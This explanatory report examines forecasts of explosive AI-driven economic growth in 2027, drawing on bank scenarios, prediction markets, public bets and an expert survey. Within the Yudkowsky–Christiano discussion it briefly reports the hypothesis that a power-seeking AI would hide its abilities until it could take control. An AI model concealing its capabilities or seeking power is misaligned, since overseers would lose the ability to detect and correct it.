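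Reports differ on the size of the loss in the worst case. Reuters puts the fall in output by 2028 at 1.1% for the world and 1.8% for the United States, while Geo News (2026) puts the world loss at 0.4% by the same year. 凤凰网, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The reports may be describing different versions of the scenario. In today's money, a loss of 0.4% would be about $0.5 trillion a year, and 1.1% about $1.5 trillion. An IMF official said even the sharp fall was unlikely to cause a global recession.

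If AI investment fell by half from Goldman's 2027 figure, the lost $0.9 trillion would be about 0.7% of world output. Falling share prices would add to this loss, particularly in the United States, where richer households own most of the shares and have accounted for much of the growth in consumer spending. JPMorgan's economists describe an economy that "flies on one engine", although they expect AI spending to slow only gently in 2027. A sudden stop is also less likely because the largest technology companies have plenty of cash and have not borrowed everything they spent.

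Supply shortages could reduce growth in 2027 even if AI succeeds. Memory chip makers forecast a shortage until 2030, which fits the IMF's second scenario well. Most American forecasters already expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates two or three times in the next four months. Higher rates would slow house building and other investment before AI had raised productivity much.

A collapse in investment would also delay later growth. Installed chips would keep running, and AI developers could still improve their software, but they would have fewer new chips for training and experiments. Chip makers might also cancel factories due to open in 2028 or later. A fall in share prices in 2027 could therefore slow automation well into the 2030s.

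## The chance that world output jumps within a year

The bank forecasts for 2027 describe the most likely outcome. They don't show how growth would change if AI did begin to replace workers on a large scale. Growth might climb for several years, giving forecasters warning of an explosion, or it might go from ordinary to explosive within a single year. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test to distinguish these two cases.

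### Christiano's test and its critics

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. He also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%).

The four years have to be over before the one-year doubling starts. If growth ran at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then reached 100%, output would have risen by 94% in the first four years. The prediction would narrowly fail, even though growth had sped up every year and was already explosive in the fourth. Output also comes close to doubling in Davidson's model. If growth moves smoothly between his median doubling times, output rises by a little over 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

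Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the reasoning online. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already raise growth almost as much, so growth should pass through 30% on its way to anything higher. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, because chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but have had almost none of humans' effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily.

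Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, expects growth to stay at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks a design that is 95% complete often has far less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, did not fly 80% as well as their aeroplane. He also expects regulators and slow institutions to hold back AI that falls short of the decisive threshold. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save hardly any time. An AI that planned to seize power would have good reason to wait until it could hide its actions completely, and its growing abilities might never show up as growing output. O'Neill and colleagues turned his remark into a growth scenario in which output follows their baseline path for AGI until 2030.

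The events of 2026 fit Yudkowsky's view of the economy fairly well. AI multiplied the amount of code programmers wrote many times over but raised the number of releases by only about 30%. Slow adoption explains why GDP growth might stay ordinary while AI improves, but it is not evidence for his separate claim about catastrophe, that an AI could gain decisive power without first becoming useful enough to affect GDP. The two men's views are hard to tell apart for 2027 because both are compatible with another year of 3% growth.

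History is little help here, because the only precedents for a sudden takeoff come from a period for which the output figures are little more than guesses about population. In the AI Impacts search mentioned at the start, Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, looked for doublings of output that did not follow a doubling taking four times as long. Besides the one between 4000 and 3000 BC, he found a less certain case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, but the Industrial Revolution did not qualify.

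He also thinks GWP is the wrong thing to watch. People who worry about AI care most about what he calls the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. That could come years before growth speeds up. AI might be better at politics or war than at running the whole economy, and winning a political struggle can take less time than building factories. A system that cost $1 million a day to run could advise a government but would be far too expensive to replace office workers. Governments might also keep their best AI to themselves.

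His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still growing at close to its ancient pace. A critic pointed out that growth in the leading countries was already fast by then. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14% over the previous five centuries. He accepted that this weakened his example and agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output.

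METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts whether much faster AI progress would make world energy use halve or double within a year. Energy use is easier to measure than real output and doesn't depend on the choice of price basket, but an economy can grow without using proportionally more energy.

### What the crowds say

Metaculus is a website where volunteers submit forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In April 2025, 221 people on its question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) put the chance that Christiano's prediction would come true at 57%. The figure was the same six months later, when one more person had taken part.

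Several other questions come closer to explosive growth. Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) leaves out the comparison with a one-year doubling. Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) uses the definition of explosive growth given at the start, and Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) applies only if such AI is developed. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* covers the whole century. On Manifold, where people trade with play money and share prices serve as probabilities, traders have bet on several versions of *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, each with a different deadline.

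| Site and event | Forecast | Participants | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling | 57% | 222 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: output doubles within four years before 2050 | 43% | 92 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: a year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | 174 | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: first year of 30% growth | 2055 (range 2035 to 2123) | 114 | October 2025 |
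| Metaculus: fastest growth in any year this century | 11.3% (range 7.2% to 28.9%) | 52 | August 2026 |
| Manifold: 30% growth before 2027 | 3% | 19 | July 2025 |
| Manifold: 30% growth before 2035 | 25% | 44 | May 2025 |
| Manifold: 30% growth before 2043 | 45% | 30 | July 2025 |

All but one of these forecasts date from 2025, and a lot has happened in AI since. None covers 2027 alone. The market on growth "before 2027" covers the years through 2026. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, so that market will almost certainly resolve to "no". Subtracting its 3% probability from the 25% for the years before 2035 leaves 22 percentage points for the eight years from 2027 to 2034. Spread evenly, that would be just under three points a year, though traders presumably put less on the early years.

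Even the 3% was probably too high. Someone who was certain that the world economy would not grow by 30% in 2025 or 2026 had little reason to bet against it, because they would have earned only about 3% in play money over a year and a half. Traders on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* also gave a 3% chance of growth above 10,000% before 2027, so 3% looks more like the point where traders stop bothering to push the price down than a considered estimate.

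The long-range forecasts are no more dependable. In July 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 45% chance of a year with 30% growth before 2043. In November, Metaculus users gave about 15%. That figure comes from Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), where 43 forecasters gave the economist Bryan Caplan an 85% chance of winning a wager that no such year will occur by then. No news in those four months could account for a threefold difference. More likely, a few dozen people with different views happened to answer each question, and the ones on Metaculus may have thought more about Caplan than about growth. Any one of these numbers is therefore weak evidence of what forecasters in general think.

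### Two bets at the same odds

In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes a bet he made in 2023 with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. If real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043, Caplan pays Barnett $2,000. If it doesn't, Barnett pays Caplan $500. They measure both sums in S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right.

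Barnett's reason is that an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one, which is also the idea behind most of the growth models. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones. He asks how output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade. But the bet requires growth of only 30%, and much of that could come from places where permits take less time, so his example is weaker evidence than he suggests.

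In August 2026, after an exchange on X, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen made a larger bet, staking $60,000 in total on very fast American growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level a year or more earlier. Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, as in the definition of explosive growth, a rebound from a recession does not count. The parties also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

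Growth of 15% in one country is a much lower threshold than 30% for the world, though its deadline is nine years earlier. Yet both bets have four-to-one odds, so each side breaks even financially if the chance of reaching the threshold is 20%.

The 20% implied by the odds only has to lie somewhere between the two parties' own estimates, at a point they negotiate, so it need not be what either of them believes. Barnett could have accepted the odds if he thought explosive growth was 25% likely or 90% likely, and Caplan could have accepted them if he thought it was 19% likely or impossible.

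An extra dollar may also matter less to people after a boom, because they would be richer. If it mattered half as much to the average American, MacAskill's side would need the chance of a boom to be at least one third for the bet to be worth taking. Moll and Ho would lose their money only after a boom, when the loss would hurt half as much, so they could accept the bet while thinking the chance was up to one third. The August agreement adjusts the stakes for inflation, which keeps their purchasing power constant but does not correct for people being richer. Caplan's stock-market shares come closer to solving the problem, provided that share prices rise with output.

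People also bet for reasons other than money. If MacAskill won, Moll would send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. A public bet shows that the bettor means what he says, and it draws attention to the argument. If AI caused a catastrophe instead of a boom, nobody would collect.

### A survey with more careful questions

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues avoided several of these problems by paying people to answer long questionnaires about the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, so it may overrepresent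 people with a strong interest in the subject.

Respondents first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues offered them three scenarios and told them to set aside how widely anyone would be using the AI:

- **Slow.** AI assists people. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
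- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid.** AI does better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median forecasts of average yearly growth in American GDP.

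| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All the median forecasts, including those of the AI experts, are far below 30%, but the extremes matter more for the chance of an explosion. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges and found a 10% chance that growth would average more than 6.4% over 2025–29 if AI progress was rapid. One year of 30% growth and four ordinary years would average about 7.5%. The economists' forecasts therefore imply a chance of less than 10% that the United States has an explosive year by 2029, even with rapid AI progress. That scenario has a 14% chance, so it adds less than 1.4 percentage points to the overall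 probability. The other scenarios presumably add very little.

This estimate is rough, because economists who expect rapid AI progress may also expect more growth from it. The survey is also less informative about AI experts. Their combined forecasts reach 10% growth at the 90th percentile, but Karger and colleagues capped all forecasts at that value to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, and some experts had gone well above it. Still, the economists' answers suggest a chance of around one in a hundred for the rest of the decade, and so a smaller one for 2027.

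Growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s is easy to reconcile with rapid AI progress, because the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030 and firms would have had no time to use it. The forecast for the late 2040s is much harder to reconcile, because by then machines would have been able to do most work for the same cost as people for at least 15 years. Yet the economists' medians imply that American output in 2050 would be only 25% higher than in their overall forecast. In the task model, AI can produce that gain by taking over a fifth of tasks and doing no more of them than people did. So either most of the possible automation would not happen, or most of the displaced workers would find nothing useful to do.

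The economists do expect some people to stop working. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 is 55% in the rapid scenario and 59% in the slow one, but this difference explains only a small part of the missing output. In their written answers, they most often mentioned slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that several also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Both are good reasons for caution about 2030, but they seem less likely to hold in the late 2040s for machines that cost no more than people and can also do the installing.

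Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about long-run growth comes mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve. Many economists can imagine AI that does most jobs and still forecast growth of 3% or 4%, which conflicts with the common idea that they would expect explosive growth if they believed in AGI.

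### Interest rates and share prices

Investors have more money at stake than survey respondents, so their behaviour might reveal what they expect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued for looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Low real rates are therefore evidence against both a boom and a catastrophe, but high rates would not show which one investors expected.

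To estimate the size of the effect for 2027, suppose that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and that spending will grow by either 3% or 30% that year.

| Chance of 30% growth | Effect on the one-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | + 0.2 points |
| 3% | + 0.6 points |
| 20% | + 4.5 points |

If investors thought explosive growth in 2027 was 20% likely, interest rates would be so high that they would be hard to explain in any other way. The effect of a 3% chance would be too small to detect. Forecasters already expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times in the next few months. At the usual quarter of a point each, those increases would add up to about as much as the effect in the middle row. Interest rates can therefore rule out that markets expect an explosion soon, but they can't distinguish a small chance from none. They also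 reflect only what investors believe, and investors may not have thought seriously about the possibility.

Share prices are harder to interpret. In the simplest model, the value of a share is

*dividend* ÷ (*r* − *g*)

where *r* is the return that investors require and *g* is the growth rate of dividends. Explosive growth would raise *g*, but by making people less willing to save it would also raise *r*. If both rose by ten percentage points, share prices would stay where they were. An ordinary stock market is therefore weak evidence that investors expect ordinary growth.

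High valuations of AI companies are weak evidence in the other direction. Investors could justify enormous valuations if they expected these companies to earn an additional $1 trillion a year, but that sum is less than 1% of world output, and some of it would come out of other companies' profits. Chip makers can also earn a great deal simply because chips are scarce, as memory makers did in 2026.

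### A checklist for 2027

For GWP to jump 30% in 2027, AI would have to take over 8% to 23% of the tasks that people do, or slightly less if the economy also grew by 3% for other reasons. GWP for 2027 counts the whole year's output, so if AI took over the work on 1 July, output in the second half would have to jump by much more than 30% to make up for the ordinary first half.

The next table assumes that AI takes over all the work on a single day and that displaced workers start new jobs the same day. In the middle column, AI does only as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining task. In the last column, AI does unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, and the bottleneck is Davidson's looser one.

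| Date of the change | Tasks to automate, AI matches people | Tasks to automate, unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 21% | 7.5% |
| 1 April | 26% | 9% |
| 1 July | 34% | 13% |
| 1 October | 51% | 21% |

People earn about $50 trillion a year from their labour, so automating 21% of their tasks means taking over work worth more than $10 trillion. About half of the $50 trillion is pay for physical work. If robots are still too few to matter in 2027, AI would have to automate roughly two fifths of cognitive work to reach 21% of all tasks. Historically, 1.7% of the remaining tasks have been automated each year.

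**Deployment.** Even if AI could do the work, firms around the world would still have to hand it over, and only 22% of American firms were using AI at all in July 2026. Developers at the software company that He and colleagues followed took about nine months to double their output. Firms that began in January and learned at the same speed would double theirs in October, when the last row of the table applies. To meet the earlier deadlines, most firms would already have to be well into the switch to AI.

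**Capacity.** About 3.5 billion people work, so 21% of the world's tasks occupies about 735 million of them. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, doing their work would take about 45 million high-end accelerators. If it needed ten times as much computation per worker, it would take 450 million. The industry expects to ship 26 million in 2027, many of them too late in the year to help, though older chips would do some of the work. The lower shares in the last column don't reduce the number of chips needed, because they assume that AI does far more of each task than people ever did.

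The displaced workers would also need tools and workplaces in their new jobs. New factories would open too late, so existing ones would have to run for many more hours, and electricity could run short.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends. If American output jumped by 26% at the start of January, the figure published in late April would show annualized growth of roughly 150%. A jump in July would appear in late October. The IMF would revise its forecasts for world output as national figures came in, but its first estimate for the full year would not normally appear until January 2028, and statisticians would keep revising it for years. If AI had made many goods very cheap, revisions to prices alone could change the estimate by several percentage points.

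Other statistics would show the change much sooner. Moving a fifth of the world's work to machines would put huge numbers of people out of work, at least briefly, and the United States counts new claims for unemployment benefits every week. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey would also show whether firms planned to use much more AI.
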